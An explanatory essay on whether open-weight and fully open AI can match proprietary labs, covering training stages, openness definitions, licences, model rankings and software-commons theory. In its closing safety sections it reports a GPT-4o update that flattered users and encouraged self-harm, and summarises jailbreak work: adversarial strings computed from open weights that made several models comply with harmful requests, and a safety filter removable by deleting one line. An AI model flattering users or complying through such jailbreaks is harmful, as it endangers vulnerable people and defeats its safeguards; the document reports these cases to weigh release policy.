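# Can open-source AI development match proprietary labs in capability and safety research?

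## What is open in an open AI model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and change it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

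Supporters of publication often call published models "open source" and hope AI will repeat what happened in software, where loosely organised programmers built systems that rivalled those of large companies. Whether it can, in capability and in safety research, depends partly on what "open" covers. Programmers write and edit source code directly, but a model's weights are the product of a long training process, and a developer can publish them while keeping the rest of that process private.

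### How a language model is made

Few developers document the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did so for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process stage by stage. The models come in two sizes, the larger with 32 billion weights.

The team gathered about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from sources including web pages and academic PDFs, and chose a mix of about 6 trillion for training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token of this text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Two short stages followed, one on text rich in code, mathematics and factual questions, the other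 on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before it answers, this took three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, many of them with long chains of reasoning.
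- In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and the weights move towards the better one.
- In reinforcement learning, it works by trial and error. The model attempts problems, many with answers that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Ai2 measured gains at each step.

All this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That figure includes running each post-training stage several times with different settings, but it leaves out most of the research that produced the recipe, so it understates the full cost of developing the model. Researchers usually measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).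 A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. For pretraining the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The balance between the two phases varies by model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with far more computing power spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

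Each stage produces material that a developer can publish or withhold. Data collection produces the text and the code that filtered it. Training produces more code, logs of the run, and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. The last checkpoint is the finished model. Testing produces the test questions, the scoring code and the results. Ai2 published nearly all of this, including the intermediate checkpoints.

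An outsider who has only a model's final weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, and it costs far less than training from scratch. Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so the stronger model can be closed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used distillation to make one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compared with Olmo 3. It trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own much larger R1.

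### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed, or proprietary, model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT models, only through its maker's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else its maker withholds. Current examples are Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Amazon's Ergo. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so that others can study or repeat the whole training process. Examples are Olmo 3; Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium; and SmolLM, from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models.

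In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, reserves "open source" for fully open models, while much of the press applies the term to any model that can be downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say that most frontier models called open source are only open-weight, because their releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline. They also stress that a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

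Some models that can be downloaded are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of which are used in any one step of computation (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At one byte per weight, the full set would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which means a rack of specialised servers. By contrast, Meta designed its Muse Glimmer models to run on a laptop (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026).

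Many models fall between releasing only weights and disclosing everything, and several groups now grade how open they are. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis awards up to 18 points in its *Openness Index*, 6 for the model's availability and 12 for what the developer discloses about data and methods, and rescales the total to 100. Olmo 3 and Apertus share the top score of 89, losing two of the 18 points only because their data licences require attribution. Nvidia shares much, but not all, of the data for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 83. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano scores 6. The European Open Source AI Index is more detailed and checks data and weights separately for the base model and the finished one, since a developer may publish one and withhold the other.

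Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data are limited in what they can learn about it. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards raised test scores as much as correct ones did. A likely explanation is that the training text included test questions, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing that text.

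Developers that publish weights tend to disclose more in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they reveal about their models. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every area. But some prominent open-weight developers, including Alibaba, remained opaque, and companies of both kinds scored poorly on disclosing the sources and properties of their data.

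### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a counterpart for AI in 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, an open-source AI system is one that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share, without asking permission. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the definition requires three things:

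- The parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.
- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- "Data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system".

The third item requires developers to describe all their training data, including any they cannot share, but not to release the data itself. They must explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. They must also list the data that others can obtain, free or for a fee, and where to get it. The Initiative does not require developers to release all the data because, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, some raw data cannot legally be distributed. A model could therefore meet the definition without being fully open if, for example, its training text included private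 medical records that the developer described but did not release.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier thinks this concedes far too much. He argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, and that a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. "Secret" is a little strong, given how much description of the data the definition requires. But Schneier is right that a description is a poor substitute for the data itself when someone wants to search it or retrain the model on exactly the same text.

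Whether or not the requirement is lenient, the best-known developers don't meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition calls for. This finding does not extend to every published model. In its introduction, Mozilla praises the Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together.

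### Licences

Weights usually come with a licence, and what users may lawfully do with them can vary greatly even between models that are equally easy to download. Permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the legal notice with it. DeepSeek uses MIT for its models, while Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, use Apache 2.0.

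Other developers write their own terms, and Lambert's survey of them shows three common kinds of condition. The first is a revenue threshold. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million, and Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 calls for a security review of companies with revenue above $10 billion. The second is a branding requirement, such as Meta's "Built with Llama", though Lambert observes that such clauses have largely not lasted. The third is a restriction on use. Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models, then replaced those terms with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Meta's licence for its first Llama model, released in 2023, prohibited commercial use, so the model scores zero for licensing in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*. Courts have not yet ruled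 on most of these clauses.

None of the custom licences counts as open source in the Initiative's sense, since they discriminate between users or uses. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative has approved, but the Initiative cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that a model with an approved licence on its weights may still not meet the AI definition, because the data and code may be missing.

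### Who makes the leading open-weight models

Until about 2025, the most discussed open-weight model was almost always one of Meta's Llamas. By February 2026, the most discussed ones all came from China, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. American companies have since returned to the field, Meta with Muse Glimmer in August and Amazon with Ergo in December. The table shows each leading developer's highest-ranked model in early December 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, which ranks open-weight models with more than 150 billion weights. The score is Artificial Analysis' estimate of general capability across many tests.

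| Developer | Country | Model | Weights, total (active) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 337 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 774 billion (50 billion) | 326 |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 323 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | 321 |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion (14 billion) | 321 |
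| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 318 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | 317 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion (23 billion) | 317 |
| InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion (25 billion) | 316 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 316 |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 314 |

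The order changes quickly. Raschka, in *Blog and Notes*, covered ten new open-weight designs from October 2026 alone, and was testing the first of Alibaba's Qwen4 models by 4 December. Every developer in the table is still a company or part of one.

That matters because arguments about open AI often confuse two questions. The first is whether published models can equal closed ones. So far they come close. Epoch AI, a research group, puts their average lag in 2026 at four months. The second is whether community development, in which many independent contributors build a model with no single company in charge, can equal a company. The table offers very little evidence on this. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with its own systems, began selling access in October, and published the weights about two weeks later. If the model had overtaken every closed rival, that would have shown only that one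 more company had reached the frontier, the highest capability of any publicly available model.

A fully open model can still come from an institution rather than a community. Ai2's staff and their university partners planned and trained Olmo 3 on a dedicated cluster, and outsiders received the results. The other models at the top of the Openness Index come from the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, which also have their own researchers and access to large computers. In his list of key fully open models, Lambert describes only BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration released in July 2022, as a large-scale community-driven training run.

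## The case that open communities build better technology

Projects like BLOOM are common in software. Programmers with no common employer built the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, and both beat well-funded commercial rivals. People who expect AI to follow the same course draw on Richard Stallman's ethical case for free software, Eric Raymond's practical case for letting anyone read and improve a program, and Yochai Benkler's economic account of why volunteers can outdo firms.

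### Free software and open source

Stallman, an American programmer, began developing a free operating system called GNU in 1984. "Free" refers to what users may do, not to price. The GNU Project lists four freedoms: to run the program, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. Source code is the text programmers write. Without it, a user can't do much to change a program, because the version the computer runs is close to unreadable.

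For Stallman this is a matter of justice. Users who lack the four freedoms depend on the developer, who decides what the program does on their machines. "Distributing a program to users without freedom mistreats those users", he writes in the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*. He sees no general duty to publish, because someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody. Stallman objects separately to online services that do a person's computing on someone else's server, which is how people use closed AI models.

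Stallman's argument for free software doesn't depend on its quality. He would still recommend a free program that crashed more often than its commercial rival.

The claim about quality came from Raymond, another programmer, who first presented his essay on Linux in May 1997. In February 1998 he replaced "free software" in the essay with "open source", a new name that its promoters hoped would appeal to businesses. Lambert describes open source as the pragmatic tradition, in which openness is the better way to build software. The GNU Project accepts that nearly all open-source programs are also free, but insists in *What is Free Software?* that the two names stand for different values.

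### Raymond's bazaar

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain how Linux succeeded with a development method he had thought could not work for large, complex programs. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, took contributions from anyone and sometimes released more than one version a day. Raymond compared the result to a bazaar. He had believed that such programs had to be built like cathedrals, by a small group of experts who worked in isolation and rarely released new versions.

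His explanation is a principle he named Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." One bug often produces several symptoms, and some paths from symptom back to bug are much harder to follow than others. A lone programmer tries one path at a time and may start with a hard one. If hundreds of people each start somewhere different, one of them will probably find an easy path quickly, and the rest can stop once the fix is released. Their reports are also far more useful when they have the source code, because they can often point to the faulty line instead of reporting only that the program crashed.

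The standard objection was Brooks's law, which holds that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Raymond replied that the formula assumes everyone talks to everyone. In a typical open project, one to three core developers coordinate the work, while hundreds of others work on separate pieces and hardly talk to one another.

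Raymond tested the method on fetchmail, a program that collects a user's email from a remote server. He released a new version at least every ten days and added everyone who wrote to him to a list of testers, which grew to nearly 300. The best idea in the program came from a user, Harry Hochheiser, who suggested passing the mail to the delivery software already on the user's computer. One small program run by an enthusiast is weak evidence, and Raymond had no closed version of fetchmail to compare it with. He also acknowledged that a community can test, debug and improve a program but can hardly start one, because contributors need something that already runs. Torvalds borrowed Linux's design from Unix, an older operating system, and Raymond took over fetchmail's ancestor from another programmer.

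### Why volunteers can outdo firms

Free software projects puzzled economists because they depended on neither prices nor managers. In the 1930s Ronald Coase had argued that firms exist because finding people, agreeing on prices and enforcing contracts in a market all take effort, and past some point it is easier for a manager to give instructions. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, called the free software approach "commons-based peer production" and argued that it uses human talent better in two respects.

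People know their own skills, interests and spare hours better than any manager does, so they tend to choose their own tasks well. Some misjudge themselves, which is why successful projects review contributions. Open projects also let far more people look through far more material, without contracts or property rights restricting them. With more people and projects to match, someone is more likely to find a task that suits them unusually well.

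Benkler set three conditions for this to work. The project must divide into modules that people can complete independently. Most modules must be small, so that contributors need only a little motivation. And combining the modules must take little effort, including the effort of screening out incompetent or malicious contributions. In his best example, tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute stints, work normally done by people with doctorates. Novels are his counterexample, since they don't divide well.

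Benkler also assumed that equipment was cheap. For 150 years, he wrote, those who could pay for printing presses and broadcasting systems had controlled the production of information. The personal computer had ended that, leaving human creativity as the main scarce resource. He did not expect volunteers to replace firms, and he left open when volunteers would do better.

### What happened in software

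Open communities have built successful software. In the mid-1990s, Netscape and Microsoft were adding as many features as they could to their web servers. Apache's developers kept theirs small and let anyone add an extension without asking permission, and within a few years it was by far the most popular web server. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly credits the modular design more than the licence. He observes that OpenOffice was also open source, but it was built as one block and never attracted much of a community.

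Linux runs much of the internet and, as the core of Android, most of the world's phones. By 2017 it also ran all 500 of the fastest supercomputers. Most of its programmers now write it as part of a paid job, so they are not quite the volunteers Benkler described, but they work for many companies, and no single company is in charge.

Studies of software faults give Linus's law mixed support. For *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to the standard utilities of several Unix systems. Between 15% and 43% of the utilities on the commercial systems crashed or froze, compared with under 10% of the Linux and GNU ones. By contrast, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009) that, in one version of the Linux kernel, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a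 security flaw as files changed by fewer. Important, complicated files probably attract both developers and flaws, so this doesn't prove that having many developers causes flaws, but it does count against the idea that it reliably removes them. Robert Glass, in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2002), calls Linus's law a fallacy, because research on code review found that reviewers beyond the first few catch much less.

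Two security failures show where the law does not hold. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A programmer adding a feature forgot to check the length of an incoming message, so an attacker could request up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was released in March 2012. Anyone could read it, but almost none of its millions of users had a reason to, and nobody reported the flaw until April 2014. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had roughly one full-time developer.

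In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful patches to xz, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the project's tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so people who read only the repository could not have found the whole attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught it in March because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the release.

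Supporters of open source can fairly cite Freund's discovery as evidence. Because he had the files, he could trace a slow login to its cause, whereas a customer of a closed product could only have complained. But he was investigating a delay rather than reviewing code, and he was lucky to notice it. Publishing code lets people check it, but someone still has to do so, which takes time, skill and often money.

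### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Raymond and Benkler together give five conditions for communities to do well: work that splits into small pieces, cheap testing, readable source, free copying and low capital cost. Training a model, adapting an existing one and writing the software around it meet these conditions to very different degrees, so a single verdict on "open AI" would mix up different activities. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) trace that confusion to software, and argue that AI is better understood as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control.

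| Condition | Training a model | Adapting a model | Software around models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work splits into small pieces | Data and tests do, the run does not | Yes, but the pieces are hard to combine | Yes |
| Testing is cheap | No | Yes, for small changes | Mostly |
| The source is readable | The code is, the weights are not | No | Yes |
| Copying is free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital cost is low | No | Yes, for small models | Yes |

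Collecting text, labelling examples and writing test questions are easy to divide among many people. A training run is much harder to divide, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the one before. The chips have to exchange results continually, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections, though some groups try to spread a run across the internet. Adaptation looks more promising, since thousands of people can each fine-tune their own copy of a model, but combining their work is hard. Two programmers who fix different files can usually keep both fixes, but two fine-tuned models may have changed the same weights in conflicting ways. Lambert listed a way to merge and share specialised models among the breakthroughs that open developers would need to take the lead.

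Work on the software around models can be divided among contributors as well as it was for Apache. This software includes the programs that run models efficiently and the "harness" that gives a model tools, files and instructions. O'Reilly quotes the engineer Addy Osmani, who says that almost nobody he works with touches the weights but that they rewrite the harness constantly. O'Reilly also cites a survey by the public-private partnership Current AI that maps more than 24,600 open-source AI projects. The Linux Foundation's *We Have No Moat* cites the string of open-source rivals to Deep Research, a type of tool that searches the web and writes reports, as proof that open innovation moves faster. Such tools are mostly harnesses, so their quick arrival is good evidence of how fast open communities build that kind of software but poor evidence of how fast they train models.

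Changes to ordinary software are easier to test than changes to pretraining. A Linux contributor can rebuild the program in minutes and see whether a crash has gone, while a developer with a new idea about pretraining has to train a model to test it. Small trial runs help, but ideas that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) estimates, with wide error bars, that about 80% of a leading developer's computing power goes to research and development rather than the final training run. Software volunteers can find out what works for almost nothing. Some AI work is also easier to test than pretraining. Fine-tuning a small model takes hours, and testing a change to a harness takes minutes, plus the cost of running the model.

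Of these conditions, a readable source is the one that AI models most clearly lack. The code that trains a model is ordinary source code, but nobody can find a faulty line in the finished weights. Publishing the training data helps researchers search for causes, though no community could read trillions of tokens. If a model gives wrong answers about medicine, users can report the symptom, as users of closed software do, but the developer has to retrain the model. Lambert regards this as the central difference from open-source software, whose users share the cost of fixing it, whereas AI developers bear almost all the cost themselves.

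The harness is readable, but it may matter less over time. O'Reilly reports the writer Drew Breunig's observation that each new generation of frontier models has more of the product's behaviour trained into the weights and less in settings that outsiders can edit.

**Free copying.** Copying an AI model, like copying software, requires only storage and bandwidth. But running Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a server rack, whereas Linux ran on the computers its contributors already had.

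**Low capital cost.** Raymond wrote that skilled attention was the only really limiting resource and that open projects essentially never failed for lack of machines. That is no longer true for training, which again requires the kind of capital Benkler associated with the printing press. Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that programmers can choose to give away their labour, but somebody has to pay for hardware and electricity, which training uses in a proportion unlike that of traditional open-source projects. The $2.75 million Ai2 spent on one model of moderate size would have funded OpenSSL for a great many years.

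Together, the conditions predict roughly what has happened: thriving communities in the software around models, many adapted models that rarely combine into one better model, and very few community training runs.

### The "no moat" memo

The best-known claim that open AI would win came from an internal Google document. According to Fortune (2023), the engineer Luke Sernau circulated it in early April 2023. A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. A "moat" is a lasting advantage over competitors.

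Sernau was reacting to six weeks of rapid development. Meta had given researchers access to its first Llama model in late February, and within about a week someone leaked the weights. By mid-March hobbyists were running the model on a laptop and could fine-tune it in hours on a single graphics card. Vicuna, which a group of universities released on 30 March, cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's Bard chatbot. Koala followed in April and cost $100. In more than half of comparisons, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion weights what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

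His argument turned on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 between them, 256 times fewer, and training adjusts only those. People can share such updates as small files and add them together, and the sum can make richer changes than any single update could. Sernau, who wrote that "Giant models are slowing us down", therefore expected many contributors' improvements to accumulate on the same base model, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose its earlier refinements.

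Sernau was right about adaptation, which became cheap and popular, and he saw early that Meta would benefit from so many people working on its design. His larger prediction has been wrong so far. The strongest models in late 2026 are still closed, and the open-weight models closest to them are also very large. The largest version of the first Llama had 65 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Sernau also expected people to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were comparable, but Lambert wrote in 2026 that he still pays for closed ones.

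Even in 2023, much of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method that Sernau himself called suspect, and trained the model on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the projects he listed also began with Meta's weights. Open developers had shown how quickly they could improve a model that a large company had paid for, as Raymond's remark about needing something that already runs would suggest.

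### Zuckerberg's letter

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest corporate case in July 2024 in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the release of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. He wrote that large companies had once developed their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux gained ground, first because it was cheap and easy to modify, and then became more advanced and more secure as more people worked on it. He expected AI to develop in a similar way.

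In the rest of the letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness would benefit developers, Meta and the world. Developers could train a downloaded model on their own data, keep that data private, avoid dependence on one supplier, and run Llama 3.1 for about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o. Meta would not be constrained by a competitor's platform, as it felt it had been by Apple's rules for phone apps. It could give its models away because, unlike OpenAI, it did not rely on selling access to them. The world would be safer because outsiders could scrutinise open models and power would not be concentrated in a few companies. Zuckerberg also doubted that secrecy would keep the technology from China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a small drive.

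The comparison with Linux overlooks how improvements reach the shared product. Programmers outside any one company wrote improvements into Linux itself, so everyone's next version was better. People who fine-tuned Llama improved only their own copies, while Meta alone decided what went into the next Llama and paid for it. The letter's business reasons were stronger, but they could change. A year later, Zuckerberg was promising to be more "careful" about what Meta released, as Jiang reported in *Meta changes course on open-source AI*.

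### What supporters argue now

Few informed supporters of open models still predict an outright win. In February 2026 Lambert thought that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to stay six to nine months behind. He expects openness to matter more for research and for the spread of AI around the world, both of which move slowly. His newer argument is that Chinese developers benefit from being a community of companies, because they publish detailed technical reports and each can skip experiments that a rival has already run. This could save a great deal if most of the cost lies in experiments. Lambert calls this community the closest thing AI has to the open-source software system, though he complains that companies still take open tools and improve them in private. The licences permit this. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models have permissive licences, which lack the requirement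 in Stallman's General Public License that anyone who distributes a changed version of a program keep it free. Benkler counts that requirement among the defences against people who take from a common project and give nothing back.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bases its argument on ownership. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares the present to the years when one company tried to control how people reached the web and an open community prevented it. His examples are a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. He writes that these people could not have rented what they needed. The examples support a claim about access more than one about quality, because a speech model for te reo Māori can be worth having without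 outperforming the leading models when no company sells a better one.

Jie Tang, the founder of Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), made a safety case for openness in an internal memo that Bloomberg (2026) reported in July. He wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible instead of being controlled by a few, and that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technical barriers. This argument applies Linus's law to dangers instead of bugs, and it has the same weakness, because it depends on someone actually looking for them. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* adds that Z.AI's models have spread around the world because they are free, so Tang stands to gain from the policy he recommends. But he has not oversold the results. At a conference in Beijing that January, in remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star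 Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he warned that the gap with American models might be widening despite the excitement over Chinese open releases.

### Four motives

Lambert sorts supporters of open models by whether they want commercial advantage, scientific progress, dispersal of power, or freedom. Most have more than one motive. His own are mainly scientific, but he also includes the career that open models offered him as an AI outsider. Separating the motives is useful because they call for different kinds of openness and some last longer than others.

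Companies make most of the large open releases for commercial reasons. A company gains when its customers can cheaply get the other things they need to use its product. Nvidia sells chips, and Artzi points out that it does better when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Publishing weights is usually enough for this purpose, and a company can stop when doing so no longer benefits its business.

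To find out why a model behaves as it does, scientists also need the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which few companies release. Small models are often enough for this work. Junyang Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, had thought a model with 1.8 billion weights almost useless. He told the same Beijing conference that his team first published one because a junior colleague pointed out that many students could not afford to experiment on anything larger.

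People who want to disperse power need strong models from several independent sources. If everyone builds on one company's weights, they can keep the version they have but still depend on that company for the next one. The cost of training threatens this goal more than the others, because it can be met only while someone outside the leading closed companies can afford to stay near the frontier.

Stallman's standard of freedom is the most demanding and depends least on results. He would want users to be able to study and change everything that shapes a model, even if the closed alternative were better. An open-weight model falls short of that standard, even under a permissive licence, because its developer has withheld some of what shaped it and no one can yet understand much of what the weights encode.

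## The case for proprietary labs, and the views in between

Companies that keep their weights private give two main reasons. Selling access pays for better models, and a company can still act when something goes wrong if no one else has the weights. Other people take positions between these companies and the supporters of full openness. Some would publish certain models and hold back others, and some expect open and closed models to serve different purposes.

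### Why selling access could produce better models

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a cycle in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Better models attract customers, whose spending pays for the research and computing power behind the next models. She had earlier published figures for 2023 to 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over those years, Tom's Hardware reported, while revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion.

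That is roughly $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year. The steady ratio doesn't show whether computing power drove revenue or revenue drove computing power, because OpenAI needs computing power to serve customers as well as to train models. Friar also lists private capital and commercial partnerships as sources of funding, so revenue doesn't pay for everything.

How people use a product also guides research. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, and Friar (2026) writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that their needs help determine what OpenAI's researchers work on. A developer that only publishes weights can't see what people do with their copies. But many developers of open-weight models, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, also run paid services that they learn from. Lambert lists user data among several advantages that seem to give the American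 labs only slim margins.

A newer advantage comes from using AI to do the research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A lab can also use a model before anyone outside has it. One of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid flow. If strong models speed up research, a lab that has them months early could pull further ahead with each generation. This argument is stronger than the one from revenue, but if it is right, the gap should be growing, and in February Lambert judged that it was holding steady.

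Friar's evidence for building the whole product in one company is less convincing. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model. It changed how the harness, the software around the model, kept earlier reasoning and managed context. That shows how much the harness matters, but open communities build harnesses better than they build any other part of AI.

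Closed labs also dispute that open models are more accessible. Anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT, and advertising supports a free version, whereas the largest open-weight models need a rack of servers. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. This is a good answer for people who only want to use a model, but it doesn't help those who want to study one, change it or keep their data on their own machines.

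### Why keeping the weights could be safer

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early scholarly case for caution. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm. But they expected some future models to be capable enough to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thought the balance would then change.

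A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, inspect the examples that customers submit for fine-tuning, and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can avoid all of these controls. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. An attacker also needs little money, because the developer has already paid for the training. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it for at most a few cents per prompt.

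Publishing one model can also make others less safe. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Seger and colleagues also doubted that Linus's law would carry over to AI models, because flaws in a model are harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software. Even when a good fix exists, nobody can make users adopt the corrected model, and an attacker has reason to keep the faulty one.

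*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have removed the copies already in use.

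A larger withdrawal followed after the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and restored access on 1 July, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer could not switch off copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

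But the episode also shows a drawback of such control. Customers lost the models for almost three weeks because of an order that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called a misunderstanding. The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only minor software flaws that were already known.

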